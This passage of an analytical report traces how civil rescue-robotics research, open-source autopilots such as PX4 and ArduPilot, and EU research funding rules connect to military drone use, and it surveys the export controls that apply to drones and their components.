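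The clearest result of that money is a drone that takes off from a ground robot. When the operator clicks once, the ground robot stops, checks that the terrain is level enough and unlatches the drone. The drone's mapping unit starts up and merges its data with the ground robot's. After pre-flight checks, the drone takes off and explores by itself while the ground robot continues its mission. The ground robot can carry the drone a long way into a mine without draining the drone's battery, and the drone can then fly up a shaft that the ground robot can't climb. Emesent reports that, in the preliminary runs, this let the team explore a vertical shaft and find a mannequin behind rocks.

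The same capability would be useful to a reconnaissance unit. CSIRO says that technology from the contest has since gone into agriculture, mining and defence, but it names no military product, and Emesent names no defence customer in its account. The evidence is middle-grade because both connect the contest to defence work, but neither says what the armed forces received. The contest also gave the team experience with equipment that armed forces buy, as the team's 2019 fleet included a four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics.

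### FieldAI: from caves to off-road vehicles

FieldAI grew out of CoSTAR, the team that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) led in the Subterranean Challenge. Ali Agha directed the team and the development of its autonomy stack, NeBula. David Fan was the team's chief technologist. In *FieldAI*, a company profile published by an investment firm, Cen (2026) dates the founding to January 2023 and calls NeBula the "intellectual foundation" of FieldAI's models. That phrase does not establish how much of NeBula's code, if any, the company took.

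The technology had moved towards military use before FieldAI existed. After the underground contest, DARPA chose the NeBula team for RACER, a programme to make unmanned vehicles drive off-road at least as fast as humans can. NASA JPL's *Terrestrial Applications* lists the two projects together, and DARPA's *Dr. Ali Agha* confirms that Agha led both teams. Cen reports that the team applied the NeBula stack to passenger-sized vehicles and in 2022 became the first to complete all eight off-road courses at the first attempt. Software from a contest with rescue scenarios therefore went into a military research programme, and there is better evidence for this than for any FieldAI sale to an army. But RACER is research, not a product that soldiers use, and DARPA had also paid for the rescue contest.

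FieldAI's main customers are civilian. According to the Association for Advancing Automation, the company had raised $405 million by the time it came out of semi-secrecy in 2025, and its customers included large construction and energy companies. Its software runs on robots from different makers and lets wheeled, legged and flying machines work together, which the association recommends for search and rescue.

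FieldAI sells its models to government and defence customers through a subsidiary, FieldAI Federal (Detroit Defense). Eric Krotkov, a former DARPA programme manager whom FieldAI describes as the "grandfather" of the PackBot, heads the subsidiary's strategy. In autumn 2025 FieldAI Federal was among the winners of xTechOverwatch, a US Army contest for autonomous systems. The Defense Post's *Swarmbotics Wins US Army Contract for Swarming Ground Robots* reports that the Army picked it for software that steers robots over rough ground without GPS.

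Under the terms in ExecutiveGov's *Army Launches Competition to Identify New Unmanned System Tech*, each finalist got $15,000 and each winner another $20,000, so FieldAI's $35,000 would be about a ten-thousandth of what it had raised from investors. The access to soldiers was more valuable. According to U.S. Army's *xTechOverwatch competition showcases autonomous capabilities* (2025), the 20 winning teams would be under contract within 60 days and would work with Army units from January 2026 to July 2027. Winners could also apply for larger research contracts. FieldAI stays in the middle grade because the links between people are strong but the record of what the Army bought is weak, with no known defence contract that has a published sum.

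The path from research to product is better documented for Overland AI, another company with roots in RACER. The company states that its work in the programme "formed the foundation" of its commercial stack, and that the Marine Corps has given it a base award of $20 million. A contract record on HigherGov (2026) lists a separate Army research award of up to $1,999,989, dated April 2026. Perhaps companies can be this open more easily when the research was military from the start, because its military use surprises nobody.

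People can also hold university and company roles at the same time for years. Caltech's *Ali Agha* page lists FieldAI's chief executive as a visiting associate of the university, and Sebastian Scherer is both a director at FieldAI and a research professor at Carnegie Mellon. In such cases, the research may not leave the university on any particular date, so the transfer would be hard to record even if everyone wanted to.

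### What an autopilot does

A company can, at least in principle, refuse a customer, but the maintainers of open-source software cannot choose who uses it. Two of the most widely used open-source autopilots, PX4 and ArduPilot, have military users.

An autopilot turns an instruction such as "fly to that point" into motor commands, hundreds of times a second. First it estimates where the aircraft is and how it is tilted. No sensor is good enough alone, so the software predicts the aircraft's state from its recent motion and then corrects the prediction with each new reading:

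new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

where K = p²/(p² + r²), p is the typical error of the prediction and r is the typical error of the reading. Suppose the software predicts a height of 50 metres, give or take 1, and the air-pressure sensor reads 52 metres, give or take 2. K is then 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, and the new estimate is 50.4 metres. The real software does this for position, speed and tilt together, with matrices in place of single numbers. If the sensor suddenly reads 90 metres, the gap is far too large to be ordinary error, and the autopilot ignores the reading. This protects a rescue drone from a faulty sensor. It also gives a military drone some protection against crude interference, though not against false satellite signals that drift away from the truth slowly.

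The autopilot then works backwards from the goal. It uses the distance to the target to set a desired speed, the speed to set a tilt, the tilt to set a rate of rotation, and that rate to set the speed of each motor. It also has failsafes, which are rules for what to do when the battery runs low, the radio link drops or the position estimate becomes unreliable.

PX4 uses a version of the BSD licence, which allows anybody to use, change and sell the software, and to keep their changes secret, as long as they preserve the copyright notice. ArduPilot uses the GNU General Public License, under which anyone who passes on a modified version must offer the source code to the recipients. An army that modifies ArduPilot for its own drones therefore doesn't have to publish anything. Neither licence restricts what the software is used for. This is deliberate, because the usual definition of open source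 rules out licences that exclude a field of use, such as weapons.

### PX4, from ETH Zurich to attack drones

PX4 grew out of Pixhawk, a project Lorenz Meier began as a student at ETH Zurich in the late 2000s. He wanted a small drone that could fly itself using cameras to navigate, and found he needed a better autopilot first. Universities, hobbyists and companies later contributed to the code. In 2017 Meier co-founded Auterion, which builds its commercial drone software on PX4.

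Auterion now sells to armed forces. In July 2025 it announced that it would supply 33,000 of its guidance kits for Ukrainian drones under a Pentagon contract. Press reports put the contract at about $50 million, or roughly $1,500 per kit. Each kit contains a small computer and software that can keep a drone on its target after jamming cuts the pilot's link. US Marine Corps evaluators also chose Auterion's small attack drone as one of several to advance from a prize challenge, according to Inside Defense's *DIU names five winners from inaugural Project G.I. prize challenge*. The drones still had to pass a cybersecurity review and a check for Chinese parts before joining the Pentagon's list of approved models.

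The code, its author, the company and the military order are all public, so this is a documented transfer to a military product from a civilian university project, though not from a rescue programme. The link to PX4 also doesn't show how much of the kit's value comes from open code. PX4 keeps the drone in the air, but much of what the Pentagon is paying for is the ability to follow a moving vehicle, which Auterion developed separately.

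### ArduPilot, from a lost mannequin to Russian airfields

The ArduPilot autopilot software grew out of the community around a website for amateur drone builders, which Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, started in 2007. Volunteers and companies have since extended the software to planes, helicopters, boats and ground vehicles.

ArduPilot is connected with rescue through the Outback Challenge, an Australian contest that CSIRO helped to organise. Each team had to send an unmanned aircraft to find a mannequin called Outback Joe in the Queensland bush and drop him a bottle of water. CanberraUAV, a team that included the leading ArduPilot developer Andrew Tridgell, won in 2014.

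The contest's organisers were nervous about amateur aircraft flying out of sight, so they set strict rules for how aircraft must respond to failures. ArduPilot's developers wrote an "advanced failsafe" for aircraft that had to meet those rules. If the aircraft loses contact with the ground, it flies to a chosen point, waits, and then heads home. If it loses GPS, it circles in case the signal returns. If it loses both, or crosses the edge of the permitted area, the autopilot can set the controls so that the plane spirals into the ground. These functions, which are documented as having been written for the contest, are still in ArduPilot.

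On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian airfields with drones hidden in trucks. Ukraine said it used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated about half as many hits. ArduPilot's developers recognised the display in video from the drones, and Anderson, who started the project, publicly identified the software as ArduPilot. The pilots were far away and reportedly controlled the drones over mobile phone networks, where video can lag or freeze. An autopilot that holds the drone steady during these interruptions is very useful.

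The evidence that the drones ran ArduPilot is fairly good, because the people who recognised the software had built it. The evidence for a connection to the Outback Challenge is much weaker. The attack drones had several rotors, but the failsafe was first written for planes, and the video doesn't show which functions were switched on. An attacker would want to leave out the function that crashes the aircraft when it strays or loses its signals, because defenders could trigger it with a jammer.

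Rescue researchers still use the same code. Prem Maben and colleagues at Lund University built a search-and-rescue simulator, partly with WASP money, that runs ArduPilot for both its drone and its ground vehicle. The simulator exchanges data with them in MAVLink, a message format that PX4 drones also use, so the researchers expect to connect it to real vehicles without modification. As far as their paper shows, they did not change ArduPilot, and their research helps an army through ArduPilot only if they contribute improvements to it.

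### Would armies have had the code anyway?

Critics who doubt that rescue research armed anyone can point out that flight control is textbook engineering. Without ArduPilot, Ukraine could have used PX4, bought a commercial autopilot or adapted Betaflight, the free racing-drone software that runs on many of Ukraine's small attack drones. The June operation depended on smuggling trucks across Russia, and using a different autopilot might have added some months of testing.

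Making a drone reliable is much harder than getting it to fly. A drone that works on 95% of flights is fine for a hobbyist, who can walk over and pick it up when it fails. The other 5% matters a great deal in a contest with a single run or an attack that nobody can repeat. Testing for problems such as GPS failure during a turn is tedious and needs funding, and rescue trials have paid for some of it.

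The reply is right about reliability, but it probably gives rescue trials too much credit. Thousands of hobbyists, farmers and mapping companies have also crashed aircraft running ArduPilot and reported the faults. Some functions that can be traced to the Outback Challenge would help an attacker, such as sensible behaviour when the link drops, but at least one would be a liability. Rescue work may have made military drones slightly better or available slightly earlier, but they would very likely exist without it.

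How much free code helps an army also depends on its resources. The United States could easily afford to develop an autopilot from scratch. A country under invasion or a small armed group can't, so free, well-tested code helps them more. It can help both sides of a war, since Russian engineers can download the same files. SwarmOS's Swedish developers will face a more serious version of this problem if they release it as planned, because there are fewer free substitutes for swarm software than for an autopilot.

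Open code makes such arguments easier to settle, because a public version history records who made each change and when. A researcher could list the changes that CanberraUAV's members made before each contest and count how many are active in a typical multi-rotor drone today. That would measure the civilian contribution far better than is possible for Exyn or FieldAI, whose code is secret. It wouldn't show which of those changes military drones use, because armies don't publish their settings.

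### What the maintainers say

ArduPilot's developers promise in their code of conduct not to knowingly help turn systems that run ArduPilot into weapons. They can decline to answer a question about releasing bombs, but the licence gives them no way to stop others from using the software for that purpose. After the June strikes, Anderson sounded mostly astonished. Jason Short, another early developer, said that he would never have predicted that outcome and had just wanted to make flying robots.

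Lorenz Meier, who started the open-source drone software PX4 as a student project, sells military products based on it. The licence lets him do this without the agreement of PX4's other contributors, not all of whom chose to work on military products. A volunteer who fixed a bug for a mountain rescue team may have improved an attack drone without knowing it.

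## European research money: the civil-only rule and defence funding

A research funder can refuse to pay for work meant for a weapon, whereas ArduPilot's licence can't stop anyone from putting the software in one. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme for 2021 to 2027, only funds civil work. Article 7 of *Regulation (EU) 2021/695* (2021) requires research in the programme to have "an exclusive focus on civil applications". The rule affects what a robotics laboratory can propose and how it describes its users, but it has much less effect on who later uses the results.

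### What the rule forbids

According to the European Commission's *Guidance note — Research with an exclusive focus on civil applications* (2021), the EU can't fund research intended for a military application. It can fund research on technology that armed forces could also use, as long as the intended application is civil. For example, a university could ask Horizon Europe to fund Tern, the invented program that divides a search area among coastguard boats, as a way to find people who have fallen overboard, but not as a way to hunt mines, even if the code were identical.

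A ban on all technology with military uses would be unworkable because it would exclude nearly everything a rescue robot does, from searching an area to relaying radio messages, along with most research on batteries and computer chips. A rule based on the applicant's intentions avoids this problem, but intentions are harder to check than a robot's capabilities.

Applicants must confirm that the proposed research is exclusively civil and that they will obtain any export licence or other authorisation their equipment requires. The declaration is part of the standard application form, according to *Is developing materials for defence purposes an eligible topic for MSCA* (2024), an advice page for applicants. The experts who judge a proposal's scientific quality also check its civil focus, and the Commission can check it again when it reviews the project. Ethics checks are a separate step.

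A reviewer would probably notice if a proposal's only user were an artillery regiment, but would find it much harder to spot a company that has a navy in mind and writes only about coastguards. The guidance is under two pages long and contains no numerical test like the European Investment Bank's old requirement that most expected revenue be civilian.

Defence companies and armed forces can take part if their work in the project is civil. The guidance names the Swedish Defence Research Agency and the Italian defence ministry among past participants. It also mentions navies, because in some countries they carry out search and rescue at sea. A project could therefore test its boats with naval officers on a naval base and still comply with the rule.

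The rule also applies to the research activities themselves, which end when the project does. The regulation encourages participants to exploit their results, and its definition of exploitation covers further research and commercial products without distinguishing between civil and military ones. A company that was honest about its intentions when it applied can finish a rescue project, add an encrypted radio to the result and offer it to an army without breaking the rule.

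In 2018 the Commission proposed a looser rule, under which Horizon Europe would focus on civil applications, but not exclusively. The European Parliament and the national governments insisted on keeping "exclusive", the wording used in the previous programme, Horizon 2020.

### A separate fund for defence

The European Defence Fund (EDF) pays for defence research that Horizon Europe's civil programmes can't fund. European Union law requires EDF research projects to focus exclusively on defence. The fund is legally one of Horizon Europe's "specific programmes", so the same regulation contains both this requirement and the civil-only rule.

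For 2021 to 2027, the regulation sets aside €86.1 billion for civil research and €9.5 billion for defence, and prohibits transfers between the two budgets. This protects civil researchers from losing money to defence projects partway through the programme, but it doesn't restrict the transfer of knowledge. An EDF project can hire a Horizon project's graduates, read its papers and license its software.

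The regulation also directs the Commission to avoid "unnecessary duplication" between civil and defence research. This is awkward for robotics because rescue and military robots share much of their software. The EU may pay for that software twice if a civil team and a defence team get money from separate funds. It saves money if the defence team reuses the civil team's work, but civil funding has then contributed to a military system.

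### From ICARUS to military ground robots

Belgium's Royal Military Academy, the university that trains the country's officers, has done both civil and defence research with EU funding. It coordinated ICARUS, a project on search-and-rescue robots that ran from February 2012 to January 2016. ICARUS had 24 partners and cost about €17.5 million, of which the EU paid about €12.6 million through its security research programme, which was already restricted to civil purposes.

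The partners included ETH Zurich, the Belgian company Space Applications Services, NATO's maritime research centre in Italy and B-FAST, Belgium's team for disasters abroad. They developed drones, ground robots and unmanned boats that a rescue team could run from one command system. They adopted JAUS, a standard that originated in the US Department of Defense, so that robots from different makers could exchange messages. The project was one of the few in this field to be useful in a real disaster. After severe floods in Bosnia in 2014, the academy's researchers used a small drone there to help map broken dykes and work out where the water might have carried landmines.

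The academy later joined iMUGS, a project to develop a common architecture for military ground robots. The Estonian company Milrem Robotics led the project, and its partners included the arms makers Nexter and Krauss-Maffei Wegmann. It began in late 2020 and cost €32.6 million, of which the EU paid €30.6 million through the European Defence Industrial Development Programme, a forerunner of the EDF. The project used Milrem's THeMIS, a tracked vehicle that can carry supplies, wounded soldiers or a machine gun. One of its demonstrations, in Belgium, focused on controlling several vehicles as a swarm.

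| | ICARUS | iMUGS |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Search and rescue | Military ground robots |
| Academy's role | Coordinator | Partner |
| Period | 2012–2016 | From late 2020 |
| EU money | About €12.6 million | €30.6 million |
| Shared problem | Getting different robots to work together | Getting different robots to work together |

This case belongs in the middle grade of evidence because the same institution worked on closely related problems, first with civil money and then with defence money. There is no known record of an ICARUS program or component in iMUGS, so it isn't a documented transfer. The institutional link is also weaker than it looks, because a military academy with a robotics group would very likely have joined a defence project eventually, even without having worked on rescue. ICARUS probably gave the group several years of practice in making robots from different makers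 cooperate, and a reputation that would attract partners.

A list of the software that the academy brought into iMUGS would settle much of this. Partners in EU projects normally agree on a list of such material, termed "background" in Horizon Europe's regulation, at the start because they need to know who owns what. If the Commission published a short version for every EDF project, with the grant that had paid for each item, researchers could count how often civil results enter defence research. Companies would object to naming some items, but the grant numbers alone would be informative.

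NATO's maritime research centre was also a partner in ICARUS and later in OCEAN2020, the defence project in which Saab's Piraya boat took part. The link is again only a shared institution, but it suggests that few European organisations have unmanned boats, so the same ones will keep appearing in both civilian and defence projects.

### When "civil" means border control

An entirely civil project can have little to do with rescue work. ROBORDER, which ran from 2017 to 2021, received about €8 million from Horizon 2020 to develop a border surveillance system. The system combined drones, ground robots, boats and underwater vehicles that could work alone or as a swarm to help border authorities detect smuggling, pollution and unauthorised crossings.

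Horizon 2020 had the same civil-only rule, as the European Commission reminded applicants in an explanatory note. ROBORDER's robots watched a large area, detected people and vehicles, and reported their positions to an operator, almost exactly as a reconnaissance unit's robots do. The project could still qualify because border guards and police are civil users in most European countries.

The Portuguese drone maker Tekever coordinated ROBORDER. Ukrainian forces have since used Tekever's AR3 drone for reconnaissance, and in 2025 the Royal Air Force introduced StormShroud, a version of the AR3 that jams enemy radar. The firm has therefore done both civil and military work, but there is no known record of anything from ROBORDER going into either aircraft. Tekever was already building drones before the project began, and the war in Ukraine is enough to explain the military demand. The evidence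 for a link belongs near the bottom of the middle grade.

This case illustrates the limits of the civil-only rule more than it illustrates transfer to the military. A drone system that finds lost hikers can find people crossing a border at night in the same way, though they may not want to be found. Because the rule excludes only military use, it does not protect people who object to surveillance.

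### The dispute over Israeli companies

Israel is associated with Horizon Europe, so its universities and companies can compete for grants on much the same terms as those in EU countries. Critics have long complained that some of these companies also supply the Israeli army. The civil-only rule applies to the work done in a project, so supplying an army doesn't by itself exclude these companies, just as it wouldn't exclude Saab.

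In July 2025 the Commission nevertheless proposed to suspend part of Israel's participation, after an EU review found indications that Israel had breached its human rights obligations under its association agreement with the EU. The suspension would have applied to the Accelerator, a European Innovation Council (EIC) scheme that gives grants and investment to young companies. The Commission chose the Accelerator because it supports technologies with possible military uses, such as drones, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence. Israeli universities could still have taken part in joint research projects.

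Israel's foreign ministry called the proposal unjustified and said it would strengthen Hamas. The suspension needed a qualified majority of EU governments. Several supported it, but Germany and Italy wanted more time, and it did not get a majority in the following months.

In July 2025 everything in the Accelerator was still supposed to be exclusively civil, so in theory no company in it was doing military work with EU money. By singling out drone start-ups, the Commission accepted that a company could develop something in a civil scheme that would matter in a war. That is a sensible view of drones, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a declaration of civil intent is enough to deal with dual use.

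Possible military use can't be the critics' whole reason for excluding an Israeli drone company, because European companies' drones have the same possible uses, and the EU increasingly wants them to have military uses. The critics' objection has to be about who would use the drones and how, which the civil-only rule has no test for.

### A robot that stayed with the fire brigade

Some rescue research reaches rescuers and, as far as outsiders know, nobody else. The German Rescue Robotics Center (DRZ) in Dortmund brings researchers and fire services together. Its task force takes robots to real emergencies, and *Lessons from the Field* (Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these deployments in unusual detail.

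In November 2024 a fire broke out at a chemical plant in a German industrial region. Two weeks later, staff found an explosive gas in a damaged reactor, so sensitive that a knock might set it off. Nobody could safely go within about 200 metres. Making the gas harmless required turning a valve beside the reactor by at least 45 degrees to let in an inert gas, but turning it could also cause an explosion.

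The team chose a Telemax Hybrid, a tracked robot with an arm, because people could carry it up the plant's narrow staircase. In a trial on a similar valve, the robot could reach the lever only by raising itself on its flippers, which might have tipped it over. The plant's locksmiths therefore made an extension for the arm, with a loop of metal rope at the end. The operators could hook the loop over the lever even if they were slightly off, whereas a rigid gripper would have required them to position the arm precisely. They marked the tip with yellow tape to make it visible in the dark.

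Driving the robot to the valve took about ten minutes. A member of the plant's crisis team watched the video and pointed the operators to the right reactor and valve. The fire brigade had meant to fly a drone inside the building for a second view, but the radio signal was too weak. A second drone outside filmed a flowmeter, which confirmed that the gas was going in.

The researchers had a box of equipment for this robot, with a laser scanner, thermal cameras and software to help an operator explore a building. They had to leave it behind because it wasn't sealed against acid and water and needed Wi-Fi, which they couldn't set up over that distance in the time available. An operator steered the robot by remote control throughout, using the manufacturer's own cameras and radio. The corrosive surroundings still damaged the robot's seals and tracks.

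This is a fairly good counter-example because the people, the money and the use were all civil. A technical university operated the robot, fire brigades and regional emergency services did the rest of the work, and the federal research ministry and the state of Hesse funded the research. The report mentions no armed force or defence customer. An army could still end up using some of the centre's software, since much of it is general-purpose and anyone can read the papers.

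This example gives less support to the hope that civil funding produces better tools for rescuers. The most advanced part of the research wasn't used, and the tool at the end of the arm was an improvised loop of rope. Geert De Cubber, a robotics researcher at the Belgian academy that ran ICARUS, had raised similar doubts after DARPA's underground contest in 2021. He thought the robots were too expensive and too hard for rescue crews to control, and didn't expect to see any of them in the field within five years.

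The robot wasn't a product of rescue research either. Its manufacturer, Telerob, is best known for the bomb-disposal robots it sells to police and armed forces, and has belonged to the American defence company AeroVironment since 2021. *Assessing the Search and Rescue Domain as an Applied and Realistic Benchmark* reports that most professional ground robots in rescue work come from bomb disposal, because few companies make machines specifically for rescuers. Of the hardware and research software used at the chemical plant, only the hardware had moved between fields, from security work to rescue.

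That paper comes from Fraunhofer FKIE, an institute near Bonn that works on both military and rescue robotics. The German defence ministry pays for much of its basic research. FKIE also organises ELROB, a series of outdoor robot trials with military and civilian editions, where teams can show the same vehicle to soldiers one year and to firefighters another. As a defence institute, it has an obvious interest in recommending rescue as a benchmark for all field robots, although the technical argument is sound. FKIE is a good place to look for transfer between the fields, but the only link shown here is that one institute works on both, with no particular result to trace from one to the other.

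### The first exceptions

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, many governments began to see the civil-only rule as a luxury. In its January 2024 white paper, the Commission offered three options: keep the current system and improve the links between civil and defence programmes, drop the civil-only rule in selected parts of the next programme, or create a new fund specifically for dual-use research.

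The first change to the law came sooner than the next programme. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* (2025), in force since 23 December 2025, makes two exceptions to Article 7, both in the EIC Accelerator:

- The Accelerator's ordinary support for start-ups may include potential dual-use applications, as long as the work also advances civilian use.
- Its scale-up scheme, which buys shares in companies that banks won't finance, may back innovation in "critical defence technologies".

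The second exception goes much further because it doesn't require a civilian application. The regulation only calls for the scheme to encourage dual-use potential "where appropriate".

The EU's stated reason is that small defence companies have more trouble raising money than other small companies, and that the EDF is too slow and inflexible to help them. The EDF also can't buy shares in a company directly. This is a reasonable argument for investing in companies. The regulation doesn't open university research to defence, and the argument for doing so would be weaker because a shortage of investors isn't the problem there.

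The exceptions come with new limits on who can take part. For critical defence technologies, a company must be established in the EU, Ukraine, or a European Economic Area country associated with Horizon Europe, such as Norway. This excludes British, Swiss and Israeli companies. A European subsidiary controlled by an Israeli parent could apply only if its host country approved guarantees that the investment wouldn't harm European security. The Commission may impose similar limits on dual-use work in individual calls. These security rules put into effect part of what the Commission proposed for Israel on human rights grounds in July 2025, and they apply to many more countries.

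The first money followed quickly, in June 2026, when the EU opened a €100 million call for defence companies that want to grow, according to EUbusiness' *EU launches EUR 100m defence scale up call* (2026). That is just over a thousandth of Horizon Europe's civil budget, but a single investment could be worth more to a drone start-up than a whole research project such as ICARUS, which had to divide €12.6 million among 24 partners.

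In early December 2026 the law therefore stands as follows:

| Source of money | Civil research that could have military uses | Work intended for armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Most of Horizon Europe, including university research | Allowed | Not allowed |
| EIC Accelerator, ordinary support | Allowed | Only as a dual-use application alongside a civilian one |
| EIC Accelerator, scale-up scheme | Allowed | Allowed for critical defence technologies |
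| European Defence Fund | Not allowed unless the focus is on defence | Allowed |

Almost nothing has changed yet for university robotics groups, which still have to declare that their research is exclusively civil. But a company started by one of their graduates can now apply to the EIC with a plan to sell to the military as well as to rescue services.

### The programme from 2028

The larger change, which would open the whole of the next Horizon Europe to dual-use projects, is still a proposal. The Commission published its plan for the programme on 16 July 2025, with a budget of €175 billion for 2028 to 2034. The Council of the EU circulated a summary that includes the sentence "The programme may support dual-use actions." Research purely for defence would come under a new European Competitiveness Fund. Science|Business reported that the research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, confirmed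 the next day that dual-use projects could get money throughout the programme. The Commission had earlier suggested opening only the EIC to them.

National governments mostly support the change, within limits. In September 2025 their research ministers accepted dual-use projects "in a limited and reasoned way" because of the threats to Europe, according to Agence Europe's *European ministers in favour of implementing dual-use projects in Horizon Europe programme*. In June 2026 the governments agreed on most of their negotiating position. The Council of the EU's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026) includes a "dual-use by design" approach among the principles for the whole programme. The EIC could also support defence-focused advanced technology, up to a cap. The governments haven't settled the budget, and a preliminary proposal would cut the Commission's €175 billion to €167.9 billion, according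 to Science|Business' *Partial agreement on the next Horizon Europe sets Council on collision course* (2026).

Members of the European Parliament disagree about the change. Eszter Lakos, a Hungarian member, welcomed it after "40 years of a purely civilian focus" and called for a more integrated approach. Christian Ehler, the German conservative who leads the Parliament's work on the regulation, told Science|Business that he was "relatively sceptical" about merging civil and military research. His draft report of March 2026 would put all defence research under the Competitiveness Fund and keep Horizon Europe civilian, according to EERA, an alliance of energy research organisations. René Repasi, a German social democrat who leads on the companion law, has warned that spending on dual use would take up part of the promised increase in the research budget.

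Repasi's worry is partly that civil research could lose money even if the programme's budget grows. If the budget grows by a fifth, and a fifth of the new total goes to projects that the defence budget would otherwise have paid for, civil research ends up with 0.8 × 1.2 = 96% of what it had before. Those figures are invented, since nobody has set a share for dual-use work. The lack of a set share also makes the governments' cap important, although the cap applies only to defence projects in the EIC and not to dual-use research in the rest of the programme.

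Universities are wary too. The European University Association (EUA, 2026) welcomed several of the governments' changes but remained worried about the programme's openness. It wants dual-use calls to be clearly identified and to have safeguards. LERU, a league of research universities, said in March that dual-use and defence research needed further discussion (comments published by ERA Portal Austria, 2026). Universities have practical reasons to worry, because the December 2025 exceptions show how quickly limits on foreign participants follow once a programme is expected to have military uses. If the same limits spread to ordinary research calls, a project like ICARUS might have to do without ETH Zurich.

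Supporters can reply that the civil-only rule never kept research away from armies and only made everyone pretend that it did. ICARUS and ROBORDER lend this some support, since both complied with the rule and both involved organisations that work for armed forces. If military use is likely anyway, it may be better to discuss it in the proposal, where a reviewer can ask about it, than after the grant has ended.

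But the civil-only rule does influence which problems researchers choose. A team applying for a civil grant has to convince reviewers that a fire brigade or a coastguard needs its robot. Under dual-use by design, the team could also score points for resistance to jamming or for tracking moving vehicles. Some of this work would help rescuers, who also need robust radios. Other work would not address rescuers' needs, such as the German fire brigade's need for a sensor box that survives acid.

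Labelled calls, as EUA wants, seem the best compromise. Companies could plan openly for both markets, and doctoral students would know what they were joining. Transfer would also be easier to trace, because the military purpose would be on record from the start. Ehler's plan to keep the money in separate funds would be equally clear, but with more duplication. The governments' plan to make dual use a principle of the whole programme is the least clear of the three, since any robotics call might then have a military side.

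The Parliament's industry and research committee was due to vote in September 2026 but adopted its position on 10 November, by 67 votes to 1 with 18 abstentions. The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026) reports that the committee wants a budget of €200 billion. The article doesn't mention dual use, and the committee may have changed Ehler's wording. The full Parliament still had to approve the position, and negotiations can't begin until the governments agree on their own budget position.

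None of this is binding until the Parliament and the governments adopt a common text, and the new programme wouldn't start before 1 January 2028. Grants under the current programme would normally keep their current conditions. A rescue-robotics team that signs a four-year grant in late 2027 could therefore be working under the civil-only rule until 2031, while a team with a newer grant could plan for military use from the start.

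## When a rescue drone or its software needs an export licence

A university team that has promised the EU to do only civil research may still need a licence to send its drone abroad. The civil-only rule is about the team's intentions, but the need for a licence depends first on technical facts, such as how long the drone can fly and how fast its camera takes pictures, and then on the buyer and the destination.

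### From international agreements to national lists

Most of the technical thresholds come from informal groups of governments. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which has 42 members, covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods. The European Commission (2025) describes the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) as an informal political understanding among states that want to limit the spread of missiles, drones and related technology. Members of both groups copy the agreed thresholds into their own laws, which exporters must obey. The groups themselves do not issue licences or punish anyone.

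The EU's list of dual-use items is an annex to Regulation 2021/821. The US equivalent is the Commerce Control List, part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The two lists share a numbering system. In 9A012, the entry for drones, the 9 stands for aerospace and the A for equipment. A D in place of the A means software, and an E means technology, which is the information needed to develop, produce or use an item.

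Military goods have separate lists and stricter rules. In the United States, the State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which contain the US Munitions List. EU governments work from the Council of the European Union's *Common Military List of the European Union* (2025), but each country licenses its own arms exports. German law also has a separate category for "war weapons", according to the law firm CMS, so a drone exported from Germany could be classed as a dual-use item, a military good or a war weapon.

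Wassenaar decides by consensus and Russia is a member, so agreeing on new controls has been difficult since 2022. The EU has started to add items without waiting for Wassenaar members to agree. The European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items* (2025), which took effect on 15 November 2025, mainly added items such as quantum computers and chip-making equipment rather than drones.

### Drones, cameras and navigation units

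The European entry for drones follows Wassenaar's wording. It covers a drone designed for controlled flight beyond the operator's unaided sight, if the drone meets either of these conditions:

- It can stay in the air for at least 30 minutes but less than an hour, and can take off and fly stably in gusts of 46.3 km/h (25 knots) or more.
- It can stay in the air for an hour or more.

The endurance is calculated for a standard atmosphere at sea level with no wind. A mountain rescue team will get less flight time on a cold, windy day, but that doesn't remove the drone from the control list.

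The American entry had the same thresholds until this year. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau in charge of the EAR, first relaxed the licence requirement for drones in the 30-to-60-minute band, in a rule in the Federal Register (2026) that took effect on 20 January. On 13 August a second rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) removed the gust test and raised the threshold for national security controls to three hours. For an American drone that can fly out of sight, the requirements changed like this:

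| Endurance | Before 20 January 2026 | From 20 January | From 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | Not in 9A012 | Not in 9A012 | In 9A012, licence for a few countries |
| 30 to 60 minutes, copes with the gusts | Licence except for Australia, Canada and the UK | No licence for most Wassenaar members | Licence for a few countries |
| 1 to 3 hours | Licence except for those three | Licence except for those three | Licence for a few countries |
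| 3 hours or more | Licence except for those three | Licence except for those three | Licence except for those three |

The "few countries" are Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Russia, plus the sanctioned regions of Ukraine, according to the law firm WSGR. It also says the August rule tightened control over the smallest drones, because the revised entry, 9A012, has no minimum endurance. A drone that can fly out of its operator's sight but has only 20 minutes of endurance used to fall outside the entry and is now covered, which matters if the buyer has links to the Chinese army.

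Drones with a range of at least 300 km face additional controls that come from the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). Few rescue quadcopters come close to that range, since one flying at 10 metres per second for 45 minutes covers 27 km.

Thermal cameras have their own entry, 6A003. The uncooled cameras that most rescue drones carry are exempt if they record no more than nine frames a second. That rate is enough to find somebody lying in the snow, but it makes a fast-moving target hard to follow. Because of this limit, manufacturers often sell the same camera in a slow version and a fast one.

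The main entry for navigation units, 7A003, covers inertial systems, which work out their position from their own movements. A unit meets one of the entry's tests if its position error grows by no more than 0.8 nautical miles (about 1.5 km) per hour without outside help. It meets another if it can track its position to within 10 metres for up to four minutes after losing satellite signals. The cheap sensors in an ordinary quadcopter are far too inaccurate to meet either test.

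Since August, these components can also determine how the United States treats the whole drone. A drone with certain listed thermal cameras, lasers, radars or navigation units stays under national security controls, however short its flights are (Fox, 2026, *BIS Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports*). BIS was worried about buyers who mainly want the camera, and Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs* quotes its concern about cheap drones with "high-performance, easily-removable payloads". The EU addresses the same risk in a general note to its list, under which a controlled part inside an uncontrolled product can still need a licence if it is the product's principal element and can feasibly be removed.

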